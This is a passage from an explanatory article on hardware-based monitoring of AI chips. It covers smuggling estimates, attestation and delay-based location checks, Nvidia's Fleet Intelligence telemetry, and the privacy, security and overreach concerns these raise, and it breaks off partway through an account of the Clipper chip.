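# Privacy, security and regulatory overreach concerns about hardware-based monitoring of AI computation

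## What is hardware-based monitoring of AI computation, and why is it proposed?

Hardware-based monitoring of AI computation uses functions in a chip, in its firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip's basic operation) or in attached secure hardware to produce evidence about what the chip is, where it is or how its owner uses it. The monitoring would apply to AI chips, which are processors built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres, and the American company Nvidia designs most of those. The United States has restricted exports of the most capable AI chips to China since October 2022, and lawmakers and researchers want hardware-based evidence mainly because the restriction is difficult to enforce. Some proponents also envisage later uses, such as checking compliance with an international agreement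 on AI. Critics fear that the same functions would expose confidential work, weaken the chips' security or eventually be used for purposes that nobody originally agreed to.

### Why regulators look to the chips

AI chips are physical objects that their holders can keep from others, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm and send it around the world. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its case on this difference and on how few firms make the chips: Nvidia leads in design, TSMC in fabrication, and ASML in the machines that fabrication requires. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule aimed at them would barely affect the rest of the electronics industry. Developers need them in large numbers, however. A leading company may train a model on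 more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the largest data centres cost billions of dollars. A regulator who wants to know about large-scale AI can therefore start by counting the chips in data centres.

Chips are much harder to count after export, a problem described in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Exporters check each buyer against the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist of organisations. A smuggler can set up a shell company within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the list. In one reported case, a smuggler ordered 2,400 chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Once a chip has been exported, neither exporters nor officials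 can reliably tell who holds it. CNAS argues that this makes the controls imprecise as well as easy to evade, because the US government restricts whole countries when it cannot tell honest buyers from the rest.

In *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, gives a median estimate that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (One H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches the computing capacity of a single H100.) The median would amount to about a third of China's total AI computing capacity, and the top of the range to more than half.

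Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. The first started with alleged diversions reported in indictments and press investigations, which totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. The second estimated resale in China by multiplying the number of black-market vendors by the volume each might sell in a year. Epoch AI then turned each estimate into a range using a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for every uncertain input. The median was about 530,000 for the export estimate and about 700,000 for the resale estimate. Epoch AI combined the two and gave more weight to the export estimate, but the result is still near the higher figure because averaging two lopsided distributions pushes the median up.

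The estimate is best read as an order of magnitude. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the listed diversions, and no court had ruled on either when Epoch AI wrote. In the larger case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in servers, but in the indictment they explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China. The estimate depends even more on the share of smuggling that goes undetected, for which Epoch AI had little evidence. It assumed that about a quarter is detected, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it gives the range inconsistently, as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. Earlier estimates by CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk overlap with Epoch AI's, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled the resale side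 of its estimate on the CNAS method.

Nvidia now accepts that smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

Chinese companies also obtain computing power without smuggling chips. Some rent it from data centres abroad, which Epoch AI left out of its count. Until Washington tightened the rules in November 2026, a chip could sit in Malaysia "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", as the fund manager Stephen Wu put it in Gulf News' *Nvidia scandal*. Tracking a chip's location would expose smugglers but not remote customers, which is one reason some proposals would also monitor how chips are used.

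### The general case for hardware-enabled mechanisms

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into AI hardware to serve a security or policy purpose, whether it reports information or enforces rules. *Secure, Governable Chips*, published by CNAS in January 2024, makes the general case for these mechanisms. It argues that if chips could report their location and stop working for unauthorised holders, the US government would have less need for broad export bans, which hurt American firms and push foreign buyers towards other suppliers. AI developers could prove that they had complied with a reporting rule without handing over code or data, and governments that signed an AI treaty could check one another's compliance. The paper adds that governments would not have to use the features immediately, but having them in the chips would let them respond quickly to a new danger.

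Much of the technology already exists. CNAS points to the iPhone, whose hardware blocks unauthorised applications, and to Google, which checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But these features mostly protect a device on behalf of the company that runs or sells it, against attackers who seldom have both ample money and a laboratory. Under export controls, as O'Gara and colleagues observe, the potential attacker is the chip's own user, who has physical possession of it and may have a state's resources. CNAS accepts that current features would not withstand such an opponent, and estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden them.

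CNAS also says that none of this requires secret monitoring or back doors, though a government could still choose a design that includes them. Its later paper discusses two hardware-enabled mechanisms, Apple's Secure Enclave, which protects the customer, and the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in way for officials to read private data.

### How a chip proves its identity

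Almost every proposal relies on the same exchange of messages. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia wants to show that a particular chip in its racks is genuine and runs unaltered firmware.

The chip contains a security module, a small dedicated processor that holds a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key never leaves the module, and the public key goes to the verifier, the party that will check the chip's evidence. The verifier can use the public key to confirm that data was signed with the private key, without learning the private key itself.

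When the chip starts, it checks its firmware. The manufacturer has signed the firmware with a separate signing key, and the chip rejects any version without a valid signature. Whoever holds the signing key therefore decides what firmware the chip will accept, including future updates. The chip then takes a measurement, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the firmware it has loaded.

The verifier now sends a random number. The chip uses its private key to sign the number together with the fingerprint, and returns this signed statement, called a remote attestation. The verifier confirms the signature with the public key and compares the fingerprint with those of approved firmware. The random number shows that the response is new rather than a recording of an earlier one.

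Ideally the chip takes its measurements inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that keeps even the machine's operator from reading or altering the code and data inside it. The operator then cannot change the measurements before the chip signs them. Chipmakers sell the same feature to customers who want to run a confidential model on rented hardware without the hardware's owner being able to read it.

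In this example, the verifier learns that a device with a certain key reports running certain firmware, but it learns nothing about the model or the data. Even that conclusion is unreliable if someone extracts the private key and loads it into another chip. CNAS noted in December 2024 that the H100's protections could not stop an attacker with physical access.

### Five functions, from identity to shutdown

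The exchange just described, **proof of identity**, is the least intrusive function and is commercially available. Nvidia runs a Remote Attestation Service that compares evidence from a GPU with reference records to confirm the chip's integrity. The evidence may go to the chip's owner, a customer renting it or, as with Nvidia's service, the manufacturer.

**Proof of location** estimates where a chip is. In delay-based verification, a server at a known location sends the chip a challenge and times its signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes *t* seconds puts the chip within *ct*/2 of the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A ten-millisecond reply means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An owner who delays the reply only enlarges the area where the chip could be. Tighter estimates that assume ordinary internet routes are easier to fool, since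 a private line or satellite link can carry the reply faster than expected and make a distant chip look near, as O'Gara and colleagues explain. Using several servers narrows the area, usually to a country or region rather than a street address. The manufacturer or government that runs the servers receives the result.

By December 2026, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence monitoring service was estimating chips' locations from communication delays and from telemetry, the measurements that a machine sends out about itself, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Whether the industry could build location checks into every exported chip is disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, who supports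 such mandates, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation.

**Reports on computation** would reveal information about the owner's work. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail. A chip could sign a tally of its activity, such as clock cycles, which would show whether a training run had passed a legal threshold (an American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set one at 10<sup>26</sup> operations). It could supply indicators that distinguish AI training from other work. Or it could support proofs about the content of the work, for instance that a developer did not train on data relevant to weapons. A regulator, an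 auditor or a cloud provider would receive the report. The raw measurements are already common, and Nvidia offers data-centre operators figures on power, utilisation and memory bandwidth. Producing a tamper-resistant record of a whole training run across thousands of chips remains a research problem, partly because a developer could split the run between sites or disguise it with irrelevant calculations.

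A **licence to run** would give the outside party control as well as knowledge. The chip would work only while it held a valid digital licence, good for a fixed amount of computation. The issuer, which could be the manufacturer, a regulator or several parties acting jointly, would sign each licence with its private key. The chip would check the signature, the licence's serial number and its own device number to prevent anyone from forging a licence, using it twice or copying it to another chip. A meter would count down, and at zero the chip would slow or stop until the owner obtained a new licence. Intel already sells a similar system, Intel On Demand, which unlocks extra functions on its chips for a fee. Licensing AI chips for policy purposes has so far been designed only on paper. The same is true of two related ideas, a cap on how many chips can work together and flexHEG, a secure module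 that would enforce updatable rules.

**Remote disabling**, or a kill switch, would let someone other than the owner turn off a chip by command. CNAS says that licensing does not imply such a power, and it does not advocate one. An owner can foresee when a licence will run out, whereas a disabling command could come at any time. However, an issuer could also disable a chip by refusing to renew its licence, and with very small licences this would not take much longer. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*. By the company's account, the function exists only as a suggestion from policymakers and commentators.

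### Distinctions that decide the argument

People who argue about "chip tracking" often mean different things by it. The monitoring may be open, so that the chip's owner knows about it and can examine how it works, or it may be covert. A disclosed location check and a hidden transmitter might provide the same coordinates, but only the disclosed check gives the owner a chance to object or look for flaws.

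Reporting also differs from enforcement because reports of a chip's identity, location or computation leave it running, and any penalty comes later from a person or institution. Licences and kill switches act directly on the chip, so an error or a stolen key can halt lawful work. Moving from reporting to enforcement may require little technical change. For example, O'Gara and colleagues mention chips that would restrict their own operation if they detected that they were in a prohibited country.

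Finally, use of the function may be voluntary, required by a supplier, or required by law. Nvidia first offered its location service on an opt-in basis, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence if they are based outside the United States. A customer can avoid such a requirement only by giving up the supplier. The Chip Security Act would create a legal duty. As of 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not passed it.

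Objections to hardware-based monitoring concern privacy, security and overreach. A privacy concern is that monitoring will reveal information about the work of a chip's owner or customers that they have good reason to keep confidential. A security concern is that the added function, or the keys and channels it relies on, will give an attacker a way to spy on, alter or disable the chip. An overreach concern is that whoever controls the monitoring will extend it to purposes, people or activities beyond those it was adopted for.

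## What could a monitored chip reveal about its owner?

Even minimal monitoring shows roughly where a chip is and when it is running. Telemetry also shows how hard the chip is working and, often, what kind of work it is doing. Reports on training runs could also reveal a developer's methods and data. The harm to the owner also depends on who receives the information and how often. Facts that look harmless separately can reveal a company's plans when one party collects them all.

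### Locating a chip by the delay in its reply

Delay-based location verification, as described earlier, times a chip's signed reply to a server at a known place, called a landmark. The simplest calculation treats the whole round-trip time (RTT) as travel, but the chip spends part of it, *t*, on processing the request. If signals travel at speed *v*, the distance *d* between landmark and chip cannot exceed half of what they could cover in the remaining time:

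*d* ≤ *v*(RTT − *t*)/2

Suppose the reply takes 12 milliseconds and the chip spends 2 of them on processing, leaving 5 milliseconds of travel each way. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the landmark. In case the reply does not travel by fibre, a cautious verifier uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which raises the limit to 1,500 kilometres. If the verifier subtracts 2 milliseconds for processing but a smuggler gets the chip to answer in 1, the chip could be 150 kilometres beyond that limit. Subtracting nothing avoids this problem but raises the limit to 1,800 kilometres.

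One landmark can only place a chip somewhere within a circle. If two landmarks 1,500 kilometres apart each place the chip within 1,000 kilometres of themselves, it must be in the overlap between their circles, which has about a seventh of the area of either one. Fewer than 500 landmarks might give good accuracy worldwide, according to research described in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). An export official checking whether a chip is in China may need far fewer, because the check can stop once the possible area excludes China.

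The location estimate is still coarse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the method as "relatively low precision". *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the precision between about 10 and 1,000 kilometres, depending on the algorithm. GPS can be accurate to a few metres, but IAPS advises against relying on it because anyone can fake its signals with equipment costing about $200. The method that is harder to fool therefore reveals less about the owner than GPS would.

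A reply shows the landmark which chip answered, because the signature identifies it, and the network address it came from. Proponents emphasise how little a reply contains, and Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, told AI Frontiers that it would reveal "nothing about what the customer's doing with the chip". He is right about a single reply, but a chip can answer only while it has power and a connection, so regular checks gradually build up a record of its hours of operation.

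IAPS itself lists further inferences that a regulator could draw. A lasting change in the delay may mean that the owner has moved the chip, though a change in the network could also cause it. A large group of chips active in one region may be a training cluster, and a regulator could use its size to make a "ballpark estimate" of the model's scale. IAPS still says the method would not permit "invasive, unilateral monitoring", because owners would use it to make claims about their own chips. That assurance depends on owners being free not to answer, but in the same report IAPS suggests treating chips that stop reporting as suspicious.

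Nvidia already has its own delay-based verification service, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) mentions a separate, rudimentary prototype for the H100.

### What Fleet Intelligence sends to Nvidia

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service collects far more data than a location check needs. It already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will use the service to verify chips' identity and location during inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. Nvidia has not said when neoclouds outside the United States must start using it, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026).

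The service depends on an agent, a program that the owner installs on the computer that hosts the GPUs. Nvidia stressed in December 2025 that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology". The agent is ordinary software, but the counters it reads and the signed attestations it forwards come from the chips. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists each data field. The table groups the main fields, and its last column gives possible inferences, not Nvidia's stated purposes.

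| Type of data | Main fields | What a recipient could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Permanent machine identifier, hostname, time of last start, operating system and driver versions | Which machine it is, how often it restarts and how current its software is |
| Chip | Model, serial number, unique GPU identifier, firmware version | Which sale the chip came from |
| Network | Public and private IP addresses, hardware (MAC) address | Approximate location and parts of the internal network's layout |
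| Storage | Disk models and serial numbers, capacity, space used | How much data the machine holds |
| Activity | Power, energy, temperature, clock speeds, GPU utilisation, memory use | When the chip works and how hard |
| Kind of calculation | Activity of the tensor cores (circuits for the matrix arithmetic used in AI) and of other units, by number format | Whether the work is AI, graphics or scientific computing |
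| Traffic | Data sent over NVLink (direct connections between GPUs) and to the host computer | Whether many chips are working on one job |
| Faults | Memory errors, connection failures, slowdowns from heat or power limits | How reliable the owner's fleet is |

The description Nvidia (2026) published with the agent's source code also mentions containers, which are packaged programs, and InfiniBand, a fast network that links servers.

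None of these data go to Nvidia until the owner enrols the machine, and the export stops if the owner unenrols it, according to Nvidia's *Usage* guide. After enrolment, every group of fields (metrics, events, machine information and health checks) and every monitoring component is on by default, according to Nvidia's *Configuration* page. The owner can switch off individual groups, including the detailed profiling counters. The agent exports data every minute, updates its inventory every hour and attests the GPUs every 24 hours, although Nvidia supports attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

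Nvidia says the agent collects only machine telemetry and state data, which would exclude models, prompts and training data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the machine records also don't contain coordinates, and Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. But an enrolled machine sends a public IP address by default, which is often enough to identify the country.

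Nvidia also says that it will gather "anonymous signals" about faults from all users to predict failures. Even if it anonymizes those signals, the records it receives from an enrolled machine identify the machine by serial number, hostname and network address.

### What measurements reveal about the work

Different kinds of work leave different traces in a chip's power and memory use. When a model answers a request (inference), the chip performs a forward pass, which runs data through the model to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change the model's parameters, and an optimiser update, which changes them. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so it uses more energy.

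In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether standard counters are enough to recognise training. They ran training, inference and unrelated work such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. They recorded nine counters, including power, temperature, utilisation and memory use, once a second across 1,404 runs. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones, distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Five seconds of readings worked almost as well as thirty.

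The classifier wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of other work as training. If 100 of 1,000 monitored chips were training models, then at the reported rates it would correctly flag about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 28 of the other 900. More than a fifth of its alarms would be false, and an owner could face questions about a training run that never happened.

Rahman and Tajdari call their signals "privacy-preserving" because reading them requires no access to code, model weights or training data. The signals do keep the content of the work private, but the study was designed to detect that training is taking place, and a company preparing an unannounced model may regard that fact as confidential.

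Fleet Intelligence collects close counterparts of all nine counters, as well as tensor-core and NVLink data that the classifier did not use. The main difference is frequency, since Fleet Intelligence exports data only once a minute by default. Minute-by-minute data would preserve the average power and utilisation that the classifier partly relies on, but would miss many of the regular patterns over time that it also uses. A training run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks would probably still stand out. However, the 98.2 per cent figure may not hold for Fleet Intelligence data and would need to be tested.

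More precise measurements can be taken from outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, and did so for models that were not in its own training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during the optimiser update. An inspector would need physical access to install such a probe, and the study covered only one GPU, so it is weak evidence of what a manufacturer could learn remotely. In both studies, some attempts to disguise training made it harder to detect but also slowed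 it down.

Other researchers have tried to identify the model itself. *Energon* (2025) identified the family of a transformer from fluctuations in a GPU's power and temperature, which an ordinary user account could read. Transformers are the type of model behind most current language systems. The average accuracy was above 89 per cent, and design settings such as the number of layers were classified with 100 per cent accuracy. *PAGE404* (2026) showed that an attacker sharing a machine with the victim could identify the victim's GPU application with nearly 94 per cent accuracy by measuring delays in the movement of memory pages, the blocks into which a computer divides its memory. A classifier trained on one cloud provider's machines also recognised the language model running on another provider's with 72 per cent accuracy.

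These results support the concern about confidentiality, but they do not show that Nvidia could identify a customer's secret model from Fleet Intelligence data. The attackers ran programs on the victim's machine, and the page delays differ in kind from the service's utilisation figures. *Energon* tested publicly available models, and the cross-provider test in *PAGE404* used a classifier that had already been trained on each model's traces. A company's unreleased model would not be among those models, though its design might resemble one of them.

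### Reports on training runs

Telemetry from a whole cluster can reveal the size of a training run even if the developer files no report. If *N* chips, each with a peak speed of *P*, run at an average fraction *u* of that speed for a time *T*, they perform about

*C* = *N* × *P* × *u* × *T*

operations. Take 100,000 H100s, each capable of roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in a number format common in training, and suppose that they run at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days. They would perform about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, three times the reporting threshold in the revoked American order. A competitor with these figures could judge how large the next model will be and, from the date when activity drops, roughly when to expect it.

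A formal report would be more accurate and could include much more. O'Gara and colleagues consider reports on the amount of computing, the data, the training techniques, the deployment of the finished model and which chips the developer connected. Each item has commercial value. The data may reveal a supplier or a planned product, and the techniques often distinguish one laboratory from another. Even the total amount of computing could reveal a discovery. If a developer matched a rival's model with a tenth of the computing power, the rival could infer from the total that a much more efficient method exists.

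For this reason, proponents want reports to disclose only the answer to a specific question, such as whether a run passed a threshold. That would protect most details, but the answer would still come with a date and the developer's name. Competitors and investors would be interested to learn that a small company had just passed a threshold for the largest models.

O'Gara and colleagues see leaks as a risk to safety as well as to profits. Developers who learn of a competitor's breakthrough could use it to speed up their own work. Even without a leak, a developer that doubted the security of its secrets might hurry to use them before others did. Monitoring could therefore rush the AI development it was meant to make more careful.

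### Who would be harmed

Companies that own chips have the most obvious commercial interest in keeping their data confidential, and their supplier may be the one receiving it. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip designers could gain from monitoring if it helped them divide the market by restricting products to particular uses. Nvidia already sells cheaper gaming GPUs and more expensive data-centre GPUs, and some customers have breached its terms by buying large numbers of the gaming GPUs for AI. A supplier could also use utilisation data to work out which customers urgently need more chips and which have bought too many. Nvidia runs its own cloud, DGX Cloud, so it would hold data on companies in a similar business. The purposes Nvidia gives for the data fields are mostly maintenance, capacity planning and performance, and the commercial uses described here are possible but not documented.

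A third party that holds the data may also fail to keep them secure. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a monitoring agency would attract attackers even if it never misused its own access. A manufacturer that held the data would attract them too. If one organisation held the serial numbers, addresses and activity records of 50 cloud companies, an intruder could get them all with one break-in instead of 50.

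Governments and militaries may keep a facility's existence secret. An approximate location and a network address could help an adversary find it, and a sudden rise in activity might suggest that something is under way. O'Gara and colleagues presume that monitoring would have to cover official users too to reduce misuse, although computing hardware is already a major target for espionage. Foreign governments have a further worry when the data go to an American company that supports American inspections. If a ministry rents GPUs from a neocloud in its own country, records of its computing activity could still be held abroad.

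Cloud customers may have the least say. The cloud company installs the agent and enrols the machines, and a customer who rents them may not know this. According to Nvidia's documentation, energy counters help show which "workloads or tenants" consume the most power, so the data can at least help an operator compare customers. The documented machine records have no field for the customer's name. But where a single customer rents a whole machine, the machine's activity record is also the customer's, and anyone who knows about the rental can connect the two. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that disclosure require the knowledge and consent of "the hardware owner or operator", which does not mention tenants.

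The monitoring functions now in use reveal much less about the people whose data a chip processes. If a hospital rents GPUs to analyse scans, Fleet Intelligence can show when the GPUs were busy, but not whose scans they analysed. More intrusive measurements could reveal personal data. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that reconstructed users' text from activity inside mixture-of-experts models, which send each fragment of text to only a few of their many sub-networks. Minute-by-minute power readings are far too coarse for such attacks. Fleet Intelligence supports only data-centre GPUs, so it does not cover the graphics cards in people's homes.

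### Does chip monitoring add to existing surveillance?

O'Gara and colleagues also warn that a government body that monitored AI chips might gain extensive information about companies and the population, and perhaps the power to decide which AI activities could go ahead. It could then increase its surveillance and control of the public beyond what preventing harm requires. They add that authoritarian governments already use facial recognition and internet censorship, and that it "is unclear" how much chip monitoring would add to existing digital surveillance.

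For individuals, the comparison is reasonable as long as monitoring is limited to location and telemetry. A government that wants to know what someone says or reads can learn far more from a phone, an internet provider or a cloud company's files than from the temperature of a GPU. That would change if a chip had to disclose which data a model had processed, or if officials could refuse permission for particular uses. The government would then gain information and control that facial recognition does not provide. O'Gara and colleagues did not try to measure the difference, so "unclear" does not imply that it is small.

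The comparison is less useful for companies, foreign governments and cloud customers, because facial recognition and censorship reveal little about what happens inside a data centre. A better baseline is what outsiders can already learn from sales records, site inspections, satellite images and electricity use. Fleet Intelligence adds readings for individual chips, identified by serial number and updated every minute. Cloud companies already hold much of this information on servers they control, but the service gives one supplier records from many competing operators. This clearly increases these organisations' exposure, though the consequences remain uncertain.

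## Does a monitoring function make chips less secure?

Any function added to a chip can contain mistakes, and outsiders can steal the keys and records that support it. The damage an intruder could do depends mainly on what the function controls. An intruder who takes over a kill switch can stop other people's chips, while one who takes over a location check can learn roughly where the chips are and perhaps give the verifier false answers. Critics of chip tracking often treat these as the same danger, while some supporters write as if a location check carried no danger.

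### The case against built-in controls

Nvidia made the best-known case against such functions in August 2025, while Chinese authorities were questioning the safety of its H20 chip. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* starts from defence in depth, the principle of using several layers of protection so that no single failure exposes the whole system. It argues that a kill switch or backdoor creates a single point of failure, because whoever gains control of it gets past every layer at once. Nvidia adds that an owner cannot remove a control built into the hardware, and compares this to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It sees no good reason to create a security hole on purpose when companies and governments normally hurry to close them, as they did with the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

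Nvidia's argument is persuasive against the controls it describes, which are hidden or hardwired and let an outsider disable a chip. It does not address chips that only report. Nvidia exempts from its criticism "optional software features, controlled by the user", such as the functions that find or wipe a lost phone. Nvidia also describes the stakes more broadly than current proposals justify. It mentions MRI machines, air-traffic radar and game consoles, but the Chip Security Act would cover only advanced chips under export control, and many of the devices it lists probably use less advanced GPUs.

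The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which also opposes encryption backdoors, applies the same objection to location checks. American agencies and allied companies would use the same chips as everyone else, so an adversary that found a flaw in the tracking function might locate chips in military or other critical systems, or even use the function to disable them. Older chips could keep such flaws after they were fixed in newer models. The group also warns that the bill leads towards a kill switch, because the Senate version would have two departments study ways to modify how illicitly acquired chips function. But a study does not oblige anyone to install anything, and the bill states that it does not require a kill switch. Hoefer (2025) is also worried about location data, and argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking could "broadcast sensitive locations"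 instead of protecting them.

Supporters of the bill answer that a delay-based check would need no such powers. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, companies could add the check through a software update and use the channels that already carry attestations. The owner would control the software, and it would have no access to the owner's calculations. The Action Fund quotes Nvidia's exemption for user-controlled software in support but leaves out the word "optional", and a check required by federal law would not be optional.

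### What an attacker would gain

The table compares four things an attacker might steal or take over. It assumes that each works as designed and that the attacker has found no other flaws.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker could do | What the attacker could not do | Who would suffer most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip's attestation key | Sign false statements about the chip's identity, software or location | Stop the chip or read its data | The verifier, and customers who rely on the statements |
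| The location database | Learn who holds chips, how many and roughly where | Affect the chips themselves | Owners, especially governments and militaries |
| The firmware signing key | Approve altered firmware that spies on the chip's work, falsifies its reports or disables it | Affect chips that never receive the altered firmware | Owners and all their customers |
| The kill switch | Stop chips, possibly all of them at once | Read data, unless the same channel also allows it | Owners, and people who depend on their services |

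**A stolen attestation key** mainly lets a thief deceive the verifier. Suppose a smuggler extracts the key from a chip in China and loads it into a small computer in Malaysia. That computer can then answer location checks as if it were the chip, and its replies will arrive fast enough to pass. A thief could also hurt an honest owner by using the key to answer a landmark in Shenzhen, because the verifier would conclude that the owner's chip had reached China. If customers rely on attestation to decide whether a rented machine is safe for a confidential model, a forged statement could lead them to send the model to an unprotected machine. Stealing one chip's key affects only that chip, but if an attacker stole the key that the manufacturer uses to certify chips as genuine, no attestation from that manufacturer would be reliable until it had replaced the key.

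**A breached location database** could reveal where many companies keep their chips, though the chips would still run. The loss would be hard to repair because moving a data centre is expensive, whereas a company can replace a stolen password or key within hours. The verifier can limit the damage by keeping only the conclusion it needs, such as that a chip was outside China on a certain date, and deleting the measurements behind it. An intruder who could also change the records might clear a smuggled chip or incriminate a lawful owner.

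**A compromised update key** is the most serious of the four, because an attacker could use new firmware to do almost everything else in the table. With the signing key, they could make chips accept firmware that copies a customer's data, reports a false location or refuses to start. They would still have to get the firmware onto the chips, for instance by breaking into the manufacturer's download service or the owner's network.

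This risk exists without monitoring, since manufacturers already sign updates for the chips they sell, but monitoring could increase it. A compulsory function might need compulsory updates, which would leave owners less free to test new firmware before installing it. Governments would also gain a reason to influence what the manufacturer signs. The Action Fund points out that a location check needs only a software update, which is reassuring about cost, but later updates could add functions that owners would never have accepted when they bought the chips. Dividing control of the signing key among several parties could make misuse harder.

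Sometimes an attacker does not need the signing key. In February 2025, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, Google found a weakness in how AMD processors checked the signatures on their microcode, the lowest layer of a processor's instructions. It allowed an attacker to load malicious microcode that AMD had not approved.

**A hijacked kill switch** would let an attacker stop chips without understanding the work they were doing. The attacker could demand a ransom, or disable all of a rival country's data centres at once during a crisis. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that lives could be at risk where chips support health care or critical infrastructure and the surrounding system has no safe way to fail. Licences that expire have a similar weakness, even if nobody steals the key used to issue them. If an attack or an ordinary technical failure kept the issuer's servers offline,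 every chip whose licence ran out in the meantime would stop.

### Why a location check is different

A kill switch is dangerous even when it works as intended, because the chip must carry out any valid command from outside. Anyone who gains the authority to send one can disable the chip without finding any other flaw. In a location check, the chip only signs a challenge and returns it. An intruder who took over every landmark server in the world could send challenges to the chips, record their responses and pass false results to the regulator, but could not command a chip to slow down or stop.

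To disable chips through the location check, the attacker would also need a flaw such as a programming error in the code that receives the challenge. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's warning about an entry point is realistic if it refers to this kind of flaw. Such errors are common enough to take seriously, especially in code that accepts messages from the internet and has extensive rights over the machine. A designer can reduce the danger by keeping the code short and giving it no authority over the chip's other functions. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is right that a software update would introduce "no new hardware vulnerabilities", but new software can have vulnerabilities of its own.

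Other risks remain even if the code is perfect. If a chip answers anyone who sends a challenge, a hostile government can measure its distance as easily as the verifier can, so the chip should first check who is asking. A location check also needs a network connection, so facilities that keep their machines off outside networks for security would have to open one. The Action Fund replies that the bill would let such facilities use on-site audits or certification instead. Finally, if the location check came as part of a larger monitoring program with its own update channel, owners would have to judge the security of the whole program.

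### What went wrong with the Clipper chip

Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy both cite the Clipper chip as a warning. The chip's history began in 1992, when AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary phone calls well enough to make wiretapping practically impossible. Matt Blaze, who was then a cryptographer at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, describes the government's response in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). The government feared that criminals would buy the device, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an encryption system with a way in for police, and officials persuaded AT&T to adopt it.

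The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced the initiative on 16 April as "a voluntary program", but the government had strong means of persuasion. According to White House documents, the president directed the Attorney General to buy encryption devices using a fund of forfeited assets. Export law added pressure, because companies needed an arms-control licence to sell strong encryption abroad but could freely export products that used the new system.

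The system relied on key escrow, in which someone other than the user holds a copy of the key. Two Clipper chips encrypted each call with a temporary session key. Before a chip would decrypt anything, it had to receive a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block contained three items:

- the serial number of the sending chip
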